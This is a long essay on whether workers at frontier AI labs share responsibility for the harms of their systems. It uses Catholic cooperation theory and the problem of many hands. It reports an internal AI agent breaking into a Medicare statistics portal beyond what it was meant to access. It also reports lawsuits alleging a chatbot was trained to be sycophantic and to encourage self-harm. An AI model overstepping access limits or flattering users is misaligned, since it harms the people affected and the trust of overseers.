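# When an engineer's work on a frontier AI project makes them complicit in its harms

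## The question, the workers and the harms

Complicity means sharing responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits, because of one's part in it. The usual examples are people who help with a single crime, such as a getaway driver or a shopkeeper who sells a knife to a man who has just said whom he means to stab. The people who build artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar question on a much larger scale. Thousands of them each contribute a little to a system, few decide how people use it, and some believe the work could end in catastrophe. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning of a real risk that AI will advance faster than anyone can understand or control it. The signers include the chief scientist of OpenAI and the chief executive of Anthropic.

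People outside those companies worry about this too. In his notes *What is my personal moral responsibility with respect to AI risk?* (2023), the designer Andy Matuschak wondered whether designing tools on top of these models, or even talking publicly about their potential, increased the danger enough that he had to stop. He saw that he might have to give up his career. If a small contribution excuses one person, it excuses everyone who makes one, and then nobody is responsible for something that thousands of people made on purpose. This is so even though it is hard to believe that one person's work matters that much when so many others do similar work.

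### How the work is divided

A frontier AI project aims to build or deploy AI systems that match or surpass the most capable ones that exist. The companies that run such projects, usually called labs, depend on a long chain of suppliers. Some firms design the processors, others manufacture them, and cloud companies install them by the thousand in data centres. At the lab, engineers first train a very large neural network to predict text, which gives it broad abilities that are hard to control. Other teams then refine it with human-written examples and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader (often another program) scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Other staff test the model for dangerous abilities, sell it, and connect it to customers' software. Executives decide when to release it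 and on what terms, and customers decide how to use it within those terms.

Five imaginary workers cover most of the positions from which a person can contribute to a frontier AI project. The first is an engineer who improves the reinforcement learning of a lab's flagship model so that it can solve harder problems. The second is an alignment researcher at the same lab who studies how to make the model do what its developers intend and how to detect when it doesn't. The third is an integration engineer who fits the model to a military customer's systems, deciding which databases it can read and how officers see its answers. The fourth is a chip designer at a supplier whose processors go to many buyers, most of whom she will never hear of. The fifth is a contractor who writes training data from home, perhaps worked solutions to chemistry problems, for an agency that may not tell him which lab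 ordered it.

Most of what these people do is capability work, whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it sooner or more cheaply. The alignment researcher does safety work, whose main aim is to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. Capability work is defined by its effect and safety work by its aim, so the same work can be both. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may reduce accidents and also make the model easier to sell to an army.

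### Three kinds of harm

Some people have already suffered harm, or say in court that they have. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states filed separate suits against OpenAI over its chatbot, ChatGPT. Iowa alleges that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves, as Levy reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026). The states also say that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it simulate compassion so that users would trust it and stay longer, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). If that is true, somebody's training work produced the agreeableness. Florida had sued in June, and the Florida Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit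 Against OpenAI*, accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. OpenAI responds that it has built protections for younger users and will keep improving them.

These are allegations, but an intrusion in Australia the same year is an established fact. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent, a model that can take actions on computers on its own, was researching medical spending without the safeguards usual in public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health body, then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September. The company's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient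 records, so the harm may have been limited to the break-in.

Other harm comes from how a customer chooses to use the technology. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a strike on a girls' elementary school in Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. According to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, the strike was part of a bombardment that the US military ran through the Maven Smart System, an intelligence and command platform it used to hit more than 1,000 targets in a day. Press reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon has not released its own findings. The platform runs Anthropic's model, Claude, yet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what part Claude had played in the strike, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO doesn't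 know if Claude hit Iran school*. He added that the use broke none of the company's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

Minab is therefore an awkward but realistic example. Nothing in these reports suggests that anyone meant to kill schoolchildren. If anyone did wrong, it would have been by choosing and checking targets carelessly, or by deciding to go to war at all. The integration engineer would have to ask which of those his work had helped, and he might never find out.

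The remaining kind of harm, catastrophe, is so far only a risk. Several signers of *Pacing the Frontier* added comments about it in a personal capacity. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Matthew Rahtz, a research engineer at Google who had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities, called for much better coordination to avoid catastrophic harms. The states have raised this fear in court too, and Xinhua reports that some of their demands would restrict self-improving models unless their developers can show that the models are aligned with human values. There are no victims yet and may never be any, and informed people disagree widely about the odds. If this risk makes frontier work wrong, the wrong must lie in exposing everyone to the danger, whether or not the catastrophe happens.

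### Principals, cooperators and blame

In each of these cases, the main wrongdoer, if there is one, seems to be someone other than the individual worker. The principal is the person or body that commits the wrong, and a cooperator is someone whose act contributes to that wrong without being the wrong itself. Cooperators are not always complicit. A taxi driver who takes a burglar to a house helps him, but she shares none of the responsibility if she has no idea what he is planning.

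In Anglo-American law, complicity is a way of becoming liable for a crime that another person commits, rather than a separate crime, as Bazargan-Forward explains in *Complicity* (2017). The helper must contribute to the crime and also have a guilty state of mind about it. Some lawyers require that she want the crime to succeed, while others require only that she know her help will make it possible. Much of the argument over AI workers depends on which standard applies, because few of them want anyone to misuse a model but many can see that someone will.

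The principal need not know about the help. Bazargan-Forward imagines a woman with a grudge against a bank who sees it being robbed and distracts an approaching police patrol. The robbers escape without ever learning of her, but the law still treats her as complicit. So the chip designer cannot clear herself just by saying that she has no dealings with the people who misuse her chips. A better defence is that, unlike the woman outside the bank, she does not want them to succeed.

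Identifying the principal takes some care with AI. At Minab it would be the military, and in the states' suits it is OpenAI. In the Medicare case, nobody seems to have told the agent to break in, but the agent cannot be the principal if AI systems cannot be morally responsible. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) assumes that they cannot, because they cannot choose to act otherwise than they do. That would leave the company that ran the agent without the usual safeguards. Where the harm is a risk of catastrophe, the likely principals are the labs that press ahead and any government that urges them on.

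"Responsible" is ambiguous. Porter and colleagues distinguish causing an event, having duties that go with a role, being legally liable and being morally responsible. They divide moral responsibility into being the author of an event and being open to moral sanction for it. For complicity, it helps to distinguish acting wrongly, being blameworthy and owing repair. Suppose a pharmacist hands over the wrong medicine because the manufacturer mislabelled the bottle. Given the facts, she acts wrongly, but she is not to blame if no reasonable check would have revealed the mistake. She still ought to telephone the patient at once, and the manufacturer owes compensation. Now suppose she swaps the medicine out of spite and the patient throws it away unopened. She is highly blameworthy, but there is hardly anything to repair.

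The contractor who wrote honest chemistry lessons may be in the same position as the first pharmacist if a poisoner later learns from the model. The reinforcement learning engineer may have acted reasonably on what she knew and still owe something afterwards, such as help with a fix or a truthful account to investigators.

### The problem of many hands

Even with these distinctions, so many people contribute in so many ways to what a large organisation does that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is responsible for a resulting harm. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980, online 2014), which was about government. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he rejects two quick solutions. Holding only individuals responsible would punish some who could not have prevented the outcome, while holding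 only the organisation responsible would either condemn all its members equally or excuse them all.

Thompson's own approach starts with individuals and applies two tests. The causal test is whether the person's act or omission contributed to the outcome. The volitional test is whether she could have done otherwise, which she could not if she acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Thompson thinks people accept excuses too easily. Ignorance does not excuse someone who chose not to know or neglected to find out. An executive who did not foresee a particular blunder has no excuse if she should have known that blunders of that kind were likely. People who say "I had no choice" usually had choices, but unpleasant ones. If "someone else would have done it" excused one person, it would excuse each of the others too, and nobody would be responsible.

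Thompson also recommends describing the outcome narrowly. There may be nobody at an oil company who caused all the damage from a spill, but a particular manager may well have caused a safety check to be skipped. Similarly, none of a chatbot's makers is the sole cause of "harm to teenagers", but if a lab decided to reward agreeable answers during training, identifiable people made that decision.

In an example from Bazargan-Forward, a villain openly collects money to hire an assassin, and hundreds of small donations bring in far more than the price. The murder would have gone ahead without any single donation. Still, it seems plainly true that every donor shares the guilt, even one whose money was never spent. So a person can be complicit in a harm without making a difference to whether it happens. The example only partly applies to an AI lab, because the donors gave money to have a man killed,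 while an engineer draws a salary for building something with mostly lawful uses. It remains open whether a contribution that makes no difference still implicates someone who never wanted the harm.

Porter and colleagues argue that AI makes the problem worse because so many actors influence how a system behaves. They also point out that machine learning lets a system reach goals without explicit instructions, which leaves its builders less certain of what it will do. Engineers also have less authority than Thompson's officials, which strengthens the plea that they could not have changed anything. But they often know more than their superiors about what a model can do, which weakens the plea of ignorance.

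Thompson concedes that even after his tests have assigned every individual a fair share of blame, the damage can be far larger than all their faults combined. For the future, he proposes appointing specific people, independent and well informed, to oversee the organisation's structure, and holding them to account if they fail to correct its flaws. That is good advice for a lab or its regulator, but it gives little guidance to an engineer deciding whether to take the job.

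### Double effect and the main views

An older principle, the principle of double effect, applies more directly to her because it concerns what a person may knowingly bring about. It holds that, under certain conditions, a person may cause a bad effect they foresee, even where intending it would be wrong. Catholic theologians developed the principle, usually tracing it to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, but it does not depend on religious belief. In its common form, it sets four conditions: the act must not be wrong in itself, the person must intend only the good effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and the good must be weighty enough to justify the bad.

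Two bomber pilots are fighting in a just war. One destroys a weapons factory, knowing that the blast will kill some people living next door. The other bombs the same houses to terrify the enemy into surrender. They may kill the same number of people, but if the neighbours were away that night, the first pilot would be relieved and the second would have failed, because only the second needed those deaths. The doctrine of double effect forbids the second pilot's act but permits the first's if the factory matters enough. Critics answer that the dead have lost just as much either way, and that a clever person can redescribe nearly any intention to sound innocent.

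The reinforcement learning engineer who foresees that fraudsters will use her model is like the first pilot because she does not need the fraud for anything. She would still have to show that the good she is doing is worth the harm. Her case differs from the pilot's because the fraudsters freely choose to act after she has finished her work.

The main accounts of her responsibility start from different facts about her. Under the cooperation framework, from the same Catholic tradition, her responsibility depends on what she intends and how close her help is to the wrong. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, compare what happens if she does the work with what would happen if she did not. Defenders of role morality look at what her position permits and requires, which may differ from what someone outside it morally ought to do.

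## Formal, material, proximate and remote cooperation

In 1679, Pope Innocent XI condemned an opinion held by some seventeenth-century Catholic moralists about a servant whose master orders him to help with the rape of a young woman. The servant does not want the rape to happen, but he fears that his master will mistreat him, glare at him or throw him out of the house if he refuses. So he carries the ladder, opens the gate and lets his master climb on his shoulders to reach her window. The moralists thought that fear of this kind cleared the servant of mortal sin, the gravest kind in Catholic teaching. Flannery, in *Avoiding illicit connection with evil*, translates the condemned sentence, known as Proposition 51, and follows the long argument over what exactly the servant did wrong.

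Alphonsus Liguori (1696–1787), an Italian priest, gave the answer that nearly all later textbooks adopted. Help is formal, and always wrong, when it "concurs in the bad will of the other". It is material when it concurs only in the other person's bad action and the helper does not intend the wrong. Material help is sometimes permissible, on conditions that Grisez (1997) quotes in full in *Formal and Material Cooperation in Others' Wrongdoing*. The helper's act must be good, or at least indifferent, in itself, and the helper must have a just reason for it, proportionate to both the gravity of the other person's wrong and the closeness of the help. By that standard the servant does wrong even if his help is only material, because avoiding angry looks, or even avoiding losing his job, is not a strong enough reason to help a rapist through a window.

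These definitions don't require belief in God. Oderberg (2017), in *Further Clarity on Co-operation and Morality*, restates them for use in secular courts. He points out that the same distinctions describe help with good deeds. Someone can help a neighbour wash a car closely or remotely, and the neighbour may or may not need the help, but nobody asks whether it is allowed. The US Supreme Court cited Oderberg's earlier work alongside two Catholic theologians in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), a case about employers who objected to paying for certain contraceptives through staff insurance. Oderberg thinks the court was then wrong to ask only whether the employers sincerely believed that paying would be immoral. A pacifist might sincerely refuse to type letters of condolence to the families of dead soldiers, but the framework gives a reason to tell her she is mistaken, because typing those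 letters is so remote from the fighting.

The best argument for the framework is that simpler rules lead to bad conclusions. A rule against contributing to any wrongdoing would leave almost nobody able to work. Grisez mentions grocers who sell food to gluttons and letter carriers who deliver pornography, and he thinks people must pay their taxes even though governments spend some of the money on things he condemns. The servant would be blameless under a rule that people answer only for what they do themselves.

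Looking only at results doesn't seem to be enough either. In *Cooperation, also with evildoers*, Pruss considers a concentration camp doctor who picks out the prisoners too sick to work, knowing that the guards will gas them. The doctor also knows that his replacement would pick more, which some people may take as a reason to stay. But if he could save just as many lives in a less convenient way, without doing the selecting, he clearly ought to. Because the number of deaths is the same either way, it cannot explain why. Pruss explains this partly by saying that justice gives everyone a reason to frustrate a wrongdoer's plans rather than advance them, though he admits that he has no argument for this beyond its intuitive appeal.

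### The questions in order

To apply the framework, a helper first has to identify who is committing the wrong and what it consists of. In the servant's case the wrong is rape, so "helping my master with an errand" is not an adequate description. Help counts as cooperation only if the principal has already decided to commit the wrong. Oderberg's earlier chapter, *The Ethics of Co-operation in Wrongdoing* (2004), uses the term seduction for persuading someone who is still undecided.

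The helper then asks whether she intends the wrong, for its own sake or as a means to something else. Grisez describes Christine, who manages an agency for temporary staff and wants a contract with a large company. The company expects "hostesses" who will sleep with its guests. Christine finds prostitution repugnant, so she arranges for an escort service to supply the women and only passes the bills and payments along. But she needs the escort service to do its part in order to get the contract. She therefore intends the prostitution as a means, and her cooperation is formal.

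Intention can also be implicit. Thomistica's *Some Simple Mistakes about Formal Cooperation* quotes the theologian Noldin, who held that if an act serves only the wrong, by its nature or in the circumstances, whoever performs it intends the wrong, even if he denies it. No good that might come of formal cooperation can justify it.

If the help is not formal, it matters how closely it is connected to the wrong. Immediate cooperation means taking part in the wrongful act itself, for example by holding the victim down. Mediate cooperation means supplying or preparing something that the wrongdoer uses. Oderberg thinks immediate cooperation is always impermissible, even for a man who joins a gang rape out of fear. Kaveny's *Appropriation of Evil* (2000) reports that the manualists, who wrote the old seminary textbooks, mostly refused to allow it except under duress. Some allowed it where only property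 was at stake, as when bank staff empty a vault for armed robbers.

Mediate help is proximate if it is causally close to the wrong and remote if many steps or other people's choices come in between. Physical distance and time are poor guides to causal closeness. Oderberg imagines a man who sets up a distant roadblock weeks before a terrorist plants a bomb. If the bomber needs only that roadblock and a few minutes' work, the help is highly proximate. Similarly, *Cooperation with Evil*, a Bioethics in Brief guide from the Anscombe Bioethics Centre, treats a firm that arms a habitually aggressive government as close to its wars, wherever in the world the firm is, and the suppliers of metal and electricity to the arms factory as remote.

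How strong a reason the helper needs also depends on how badly the principal needs the help. Giving a fraudster a password requires a stronger reason if nobody else knows it than if he could easily get it elsewhere. A helper whom the principal could replace therefore needs a weaker reason, but she still needs one.

The helper weighs her reason for acting only at this stage. The graver the wrong, and the closer and more necessary the help, the better the reason must be. Oderberg gives a case at each extreme. In the first, a gang member supplies an essential weapon for a murder because he would otherwise lose a little face. In the second, a council employee's boss wants a shredder repaired so that he can destroy evidence of a petty offence. He could have asked several other people, but he would sack her if she refused, so she finds someone to repair it.

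The last consideration is scandal, which in theology means doing something that makes other people more likely to do wrong. Grisez observes that a respectable helper reassures the wrongdoer and gives onlookers an excuse. If trainee doctors save their careers by taking part in procedures they believe to be wrong, colleagues who would lose little by refusing may follow them. Grisez thinks this alone might oblige the trainees to refuse.

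These steps apply the principle of double effect to bad effects that are someone else's wrongdoing. The condition that the act must not be wrong in itself rules out immediate cooperation, and the condition that the person must intend only the good effect rules out formal cooperation. Because the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, the helper's benefit must not come from the wrong. Oderberg's example is Tom, who disapproves of people-trafficking but gives a trafficker money for a boat because the trafficker will repay him double from the proceeds. The fourth condition is that the good must be weighty enough, and how weighty it must be depends on how close the help is to the wrong and how necessary the help is to it.

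Anyone who rejects double effect will therefore probably reject much of the framework. But Pruss thinks intention also matters for a separate reason. The more intimate the cooperation, the stronger the case against it, and sharing the wrongdoer's goals is surely one way to be intimately involved in the project.

### One driver, several changes

Suppose a woman drives a tanker for a metal-plating company. To save money, the owner has some of the company's toxic waste dumped into a river, and the water is making people in a village downstream ill. She takes the waste to a yard on the riverbank, where a night crew pumps it into the river. She knows which loads will be dumped. She hates this, but the owner would sack her if she refused, and she would need a few months to find another job that paid as well. Two other drivers could take the load in her place.

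The owner and the crew who carry out his orders are the principals, and the wrong is poisoning the villagers' water. The driver does not seem to intend it. She would earn the same if the crew sent the load to a treatment plant, and she would be relieved if they did. Her help is material and mediate, because she delivers the waste but does not dump it. It is also proximate, because the crew only have to start the pump, though the owner could manage without her. Refusing would mean a few lean months for her, but that does not justify helping while the water is making people ill. She ought to refuse, and this is even clearer if younger drivers follow her example.

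Some changes to the case would make her cooperation wrong without any need for weighing. If the owner paid her a share of what he saved on each dumped load, she would be profiting from the dumping itself, as Tom does from the trafficking. If she started the pump herself, she would be taking part in the poisoning, and on Oderberg's view her reluctance would not make that permissible.

Other changes reverse the verdict by altering the balance. If she is a mechanic who services the company's whole fleet, most of which does lawful work, her help is remote, and needing the job is probably reason enough to give it. If she still drives the tanker but the waste only makes the river smell for a day, an ordinary wage could justify driving it. If the waste is poisonous but the owner threatens to kill her son, she may well be justified in driving, since two other people could do the job and her refusal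 would probably not save anyone.

Now suppose that most loads go to a licensed plant and she cannot tell which ones the crew will dump. Each trip then has a lawful purpose of its own. Bioethics in Brief discusses a similar case, in which a hospital cleaner works in an operating theatre where doctors perform many procedures he thinks gravely wrong. He may keep the job for now if his family depends on it, but he may still have a duty to look for other work. That seems right for the driver too.

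Some changes to the case make little difference. If the yard is fifty miles from the river and a pipe carries the waste the rest of the way, her help is just as close. If she is the only driver licensed for such loads, her refusal would stop the dumping. That strengthens the case for refusing, but she ought to refuse even without it. If twenty other drivers would take her place instead of two, a few months' wages would still be a poor reason to bring poison to the riverbank.

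### Whether the helper shares the intention

A strict reader could object that the original driver implicitly intends the dumping, since driving to the riverbank with a load she knows the crew will dump seems to have no other purpose. Her cooperation would then be formal, and even the threat to her son would not excuse her. The framework's defenders disagree about cases like this.

Grisez counts help as formal only if the helper and the wrongdoer share some bad intention. Two police officers, George and Jane, have orders to keep anti-abortion campaigners from talking to women outside a clinic. George has invested in the clinic and wants the abortions to go ahead. Jane opposes abortion and obeys only because she fears losing her job. Grisez, who holds that abortion is gravely wrong, says George cooperates formally and Jane only materially, though they carry out the same orders.

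Flannery thinks this is narrower than what Liguori meant. Liguori wrote of contributing to the wrongdoer's will, which one can do without sharing his intention. Flannery's example is a medical student who also opposes abortion but hands the surgeon instruments to avoid failing his internship. The student's action makes sense only as part of the operation, so Flannery calls it formal cooperation. A receptionist who has never thought about the issue, and who keeps visitors out during every kind of operation, is probably cooperating only materially, because his work has a purpose whichever operation is being performed.

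Charles Capps and Adam Bailey had a similar dispute. In *Formal and Material Cooperation with Evil* (2015), Capps opposed the permissive reading of Liguori and developed a stricter one. Bailey replied in *Shared Intention and Cooperation with Evil* (2018) that Capps's idea of sharing an intention covers too many helpers and so leads to mistaken verdicts.

Both readings can condemn the servant with the ladder, because his excuse is so weak. They differ when the threat is extreme. Proposition 51 mentions mistreatment, angry looks and expulsion, so condemning it does not settle what a servant may do to save his life. Liguori's own remarks give some support to each reading. According to Flannery, he said that not even fear of death could excuse keeping watch for an assassin, yet he called holding a ladder for a thief "truly indifferent", meaning it could be right or wrong depending on its purpose.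 He also condemned a servant who carries small presents to a prostitute for his master, which looks no worse in itself than holding a ladder. In his book *Cooperation with Evil* (2019), Flannery accepts most of Liguori's verdicts but argues that the philosophy behind them often lacks coherence.

The permissive reading handles at least one case better. Pruss thinks a man with a gun to his head may drive a murderer to her hideout, though he may not commit a murder for her under the same threat. Most people would agree. But the drive serves only her escape, so a strict reader seems bound to call it formal cooperation and forbid it.

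The permissive reading is more vulnerable to the objection that people can easily redescribe their intentions. The servant can claim to have only steadied a ladder, and the medical student to have only passed a clamp. Bioethics in Brief answers with the example of a midwife who says she merely passes instruments to keep her job. She passes the right instrument at the right moment, and the only explanation is that she is trying to make the operation work. An honest account of what someone intends must therefore include the means as well as the final goal.

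Thomistica goes further and holds that circumstances can determine what a person intends. If a gangster asks for free goods at a new shop in a part of town that the mafia controls, a shopkeeper who hands them over is giving in to extortion, and cannot make it a promotional offer by deciding to think of it as one.

The midwife is the better example. The shopkeeper gives in, but he is also the victim, and giving in does not show that he intends the extortion to succeed. The midwife adjusts what she does so that the operation will succeed. If she dropped an instrument, she would hand over another. The tanker driver would not mend the crew's pump if it broke down, which is some evidence that she does not share their aim. Even if a helper redescribes his help and persuades everyone that it is only material, he still has to justify it, and very few people have a good enough reason to give close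 help with a grave wrong.

Watt (2021), in *Cooperation in evil or complicity in evil*, argues that people who mean well can still formally cooperate in wrongdoing. Suppose a man is about to shoot someone dead and a bystander urges him to aim for the legs. If she intends him to do that, she intends a wrong, though a smaller one than he had planned. Watt distinguishes this from telling him what not to do, so the bystander could say "Don't kill him."

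Watt's harder example is a spy who tricks an enemy soldier into pulling a lever. The soldier believes the lever will gas civilians, but pulling it only distracts him, which saves lives. Even if the soldier just likes pulling levers and has no wish to kill anyone, his choice is wrong given what he believes, and the spy intends him to make it. Watt calls this formal cooperation too. In his earlier book *Living a Christian Life* (1993), Grisez also counts intending another person's sin as one kind of formal cooperation.

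This follows if morality concerns what people intend rather than what results, as Watt believes. But the man who limps away with a leg wound would surely thank the bystander, and so would the people whom the spy saved. A secular defender of the framework could drop this extension and keep the rest. Someone who hopes to push an organisation towards a lesser wrong needs to know whether the extension holds.

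### Weighing without a common measure

The framework provides no way to measure "proportionate" or "remote". If a helper cannot say how remote her help must be, critics may suspect that she reaches her verdict first and picks the labels afterwards. Grisez, who defends the framework, concedes that the manualists never agreed on exact criteria for telling proximate help from remote. He also denies that any single standard could measure a family's income against a stranger's health.

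Grisez asks the helper to set out the reasons for and against, rather than calculate, and to look for another way to achieve the same good. She should also check whether she has motives that are not really reasons. In one of his examples, a woman whose job involves her in her employer's wrongdoing is reluctant to leave two colleagues she likes. She realises that she already sees them outside work and could go on doing so, and that she should look for another job. If the answer is still unclear, the helper applies the Golden Rule to each person her choice would affect. If the arguments still seem equally strong, she may choose either way. Oderberg is more cautious and suggests that a helper in doubt should take the safer course, at least where the wrong is serious.

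Grisez also argues that closeness matters only because of what usually comes with it. Suppose Pedro buys produce for a grocery chain from growers who mistreat their migrant workers. In time the mistreatment bothers him less. The workers may come to see him as one of the people exploiting them, and if he ever campaigns on their behalf, nobody will take him seriously while he keeps buying from the growers. A helper can look for such effects more easily than she can measure her distance from a wrong. But the approach has the awkward implication that Pedro's closeness to the mistreatment would not count against him if the work could not change his attitude and nobody knew about it.

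Kaveny keeps the traditional categories because they alert people to two dangers. The first is that the helper can come to see herself as the wrongdoer sees her. A secretary who types her boss's blackmail letter knows that he regards her as setting the blackmail in motion, and she may come to see herself as a blackmailer. The second danger is self-deception. An employee whose career depends on a project easily begins to want it to succeed, and then invents reasons why that is all right. This is a serious problem for a method that relies on the helper's own judgement, because the helper is often paid for the work she is judging.

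Oderberg answers the worry about measurement by saying that closeness is always relative. Handing a surgeon an instrument is closer to the operation than giving the anaesthetic, which is closer than bringing the patient a meal beforehand. People can put these in order without a number, and can see that the tanker driver bears more responsibility than the mechanic. Courts apply terms like "reasonable care" in much the same way. But putting cases in order does not show how much danger to a village a family's income can justify, and careful people will sometimes disagree. Pruss, who doubts that any general rule exists, recommends that people leave a safety margin by avoiding even cooperation they could defend, unless they have a strong reason for it.

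### Cases that the distinction fits badly

Flannery's deeper complaint is that a theory about one helper and one wrongdoer leaves out the victim and is awkward to apply to hospitals, universities and other organisations. He prefers the approach of Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, who wrote no separate treatise on cooperation and treated such cases as questions of justice. When Aquinas discusses theft, he asks who caused it and who must make amends, which can include people who never touched the stolen goods. He holds that a person who orders a harm bears more guilt than the one who carries it out. On this approach, intention is only one of the circumstances that make an act wrong. Negligence can also make it wrong, even if the person is unaware of the harm she is causing.

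Flannery uses this approach in the dispute over the Little Sisters of the Poor, an order of nuns who run homes for the elderly. US rules excused them from providing contraceptive insurance for their staff if they signed a form objecting to it. Their insurance administrator then had to arrange the cover. By its own wording, the form was an instrument under which the insurance plan operated. Flannery argues that the nuns would have started the process by signing it, which would have made them closer to people who order a wrong than to people who help with one.

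Oderberg disagrees, comparing the form to a pacifist's registration as a conscientious objector. The pacifist does not help to wage the war by registering, even if the army then drafts someone else. The comparison holds if the form only recorded an objection, but Flannery's argument depends on the form having done more. Both writers condemn cooperation in what the nuns objected to, and they disagree about the nuns because they disagree about what the form did.

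Liguori's distinction is also of little use when the wrong is already over. Nobody can help commit a crime that has finished, but people can still benefit from it. Kaveny calls this appropriation of evil and treats it as the mirror image of cooperation. Her examples include a scientist who uses data from Nazi experiments on prisoners, and a worker who accepts a promotion that is open only because the company unjustly fired a colleague. People can also appropriate wrongs that have not happened yet. An undertaker who opens near Al Capone's headquarters expects murders and profits from them, but he does not intend them, because he has no influence over whether they happen.

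Kaveny's equivalent of formal cooperation is ratifying the wrong, or adopting it as one's own, as a neo-Nazi researcher would when using data from Nazi experiments. This is never permissible. A person who doesn't ratify the wrong must still weigh the good she hopes to do against dangers much like those faced by people who help wrongdoers. For example, a scientist who comes to depend on the Nazi data may gradually view the experiments more favorably.

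Pruss objects that this category puts very different people together. A police officer also makes a living from crime, yet nobody thinks she needs an excuse. He argues that she works against the criminals' plans, while the scientist uses the data much as the Nazi doctors meant later researchers to use them. Pruss therefore counts the scientist as a cooperator. He adds that the longer ago a wrong took place, the less likely it is that a later use of its results was part of the wrongdoer's plan. He applies the same idea to a taxi driver who takes an alcoholic to a bar, and who is therefore carrying out part of her plan. If she takes an automated train instead, the person who switches on the line every morning is not carrying out her plan, because he would do so whether or not she was travelling. The taxi driver therefore needs a better reason for helping than he does, even though she reaches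 the bar in both cases.

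## The cooperation framework applied to staff at AI labs

Unlike the tanker driver, who knows that her employer is poisoning a river, an engineer at an AI lab may not be able to name the wrong that her work serves. Until she can, it is too early to ask how closely she cooperates in it. If the lab does nothing wrong by building its model, and nobody later uses the model to wrong anyone, she is not complicit in anything, however important her work was.

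An engineer's work could plausibly contribute to three wrongs. A customer may use the model unjustly, which makes the customer the principal wrongdoer. The lab may release a product that it knows will hurt people. Or the lab may wrong everyone by building systems that could cause a catastrophe, even if no catastrophe ever happens. The engineer can be close to one wrong and far from another, so she needs to consider each separately.

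### A customer's unjust use

People disagree about which uses are unjust, and in 2026 one such disagreement went to court. The US military had used Claude since 2024, according to a court order reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security work, but it still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept his wording, and it refused on the 26th, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion.

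The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). In early March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, a label meant for products that could expose the military to spying or sabotage. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from hiring it as a subcontractor.

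Anthropic sued in two courts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record "slim" and found one version of the designation unconstitutional (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The federal appeals court in Washington, reviewing a designation under a different law, rejected Anthropic's challenge by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably grant the request.

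The appeals judges were deciding what the law allows Hegseth to do, not whether the two uses are wrong. Fourteen scholars, the Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026), argued in a brief to the same court that both uses are wrong. Their case against mass surveillance begins with privacy. They accept that privacy has limits but think a government that harvests private communications treats people as objects and their relationships as data. They also appeal to subsidiarity, the principle that the smallest and most local competent body should make a decision. Mass surveillance gives the power to judge people to a distant authority that knows little about their lives.

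Their case against autonomous weapons comes from just war theory, which sets conditions for going to war and for fighting it. Before using force, someone must judge whether it is proportionate to the military goal and whether it will spare civilians. The scholars think only a human being can make these judgements, so no autonomous weapon could meet the conditions, however reliable it was. Anthropic's objection is narrower. Amodei wrote that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons".

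An engineer needs to know which of them is right. If reliability is the only problem, making the model more reliable helps to solve it, but if the scholars are right, the same work makes a wrongful weapon more effective. A serious objection to the scholars' view is that a machine that killed fewer civilians than tired and frightened soldiers do would seem to be an improvement, at least for the civilians. The scholars reply that handing the decision to a machine obscures who is responsible for the deaths. That is a real drawback, but it is hard to believe that it would outweigh saving a large number of lives.

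Pope Leo XIV (2026), in *Magnifica Humanitas*, a letter to the whole Church published in May, agrees with the scholars that nobody may entrust lethal decisions to artificial systems. But he also calls just war theory "outdated", because governments have often used it to justify any war, and he keeps only a right to self-defence "in the strictest sense". On this view, if the attack on Iran was not self-defence in that sense, the wrong was the war itself, and even careful and accurate strikes would have served it.

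### The integration engineer and the strike list

The integration engineer can't rely on Anthropic's refusal to allow two uses of Claude to show that he isn't complicit. If humans made the final decisions in the Iran conflict, as the US military says in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026), the strike on the school at Minab was neither of those uses. The strike came the day after Trump's order, and the platform used for it was still running Claude.

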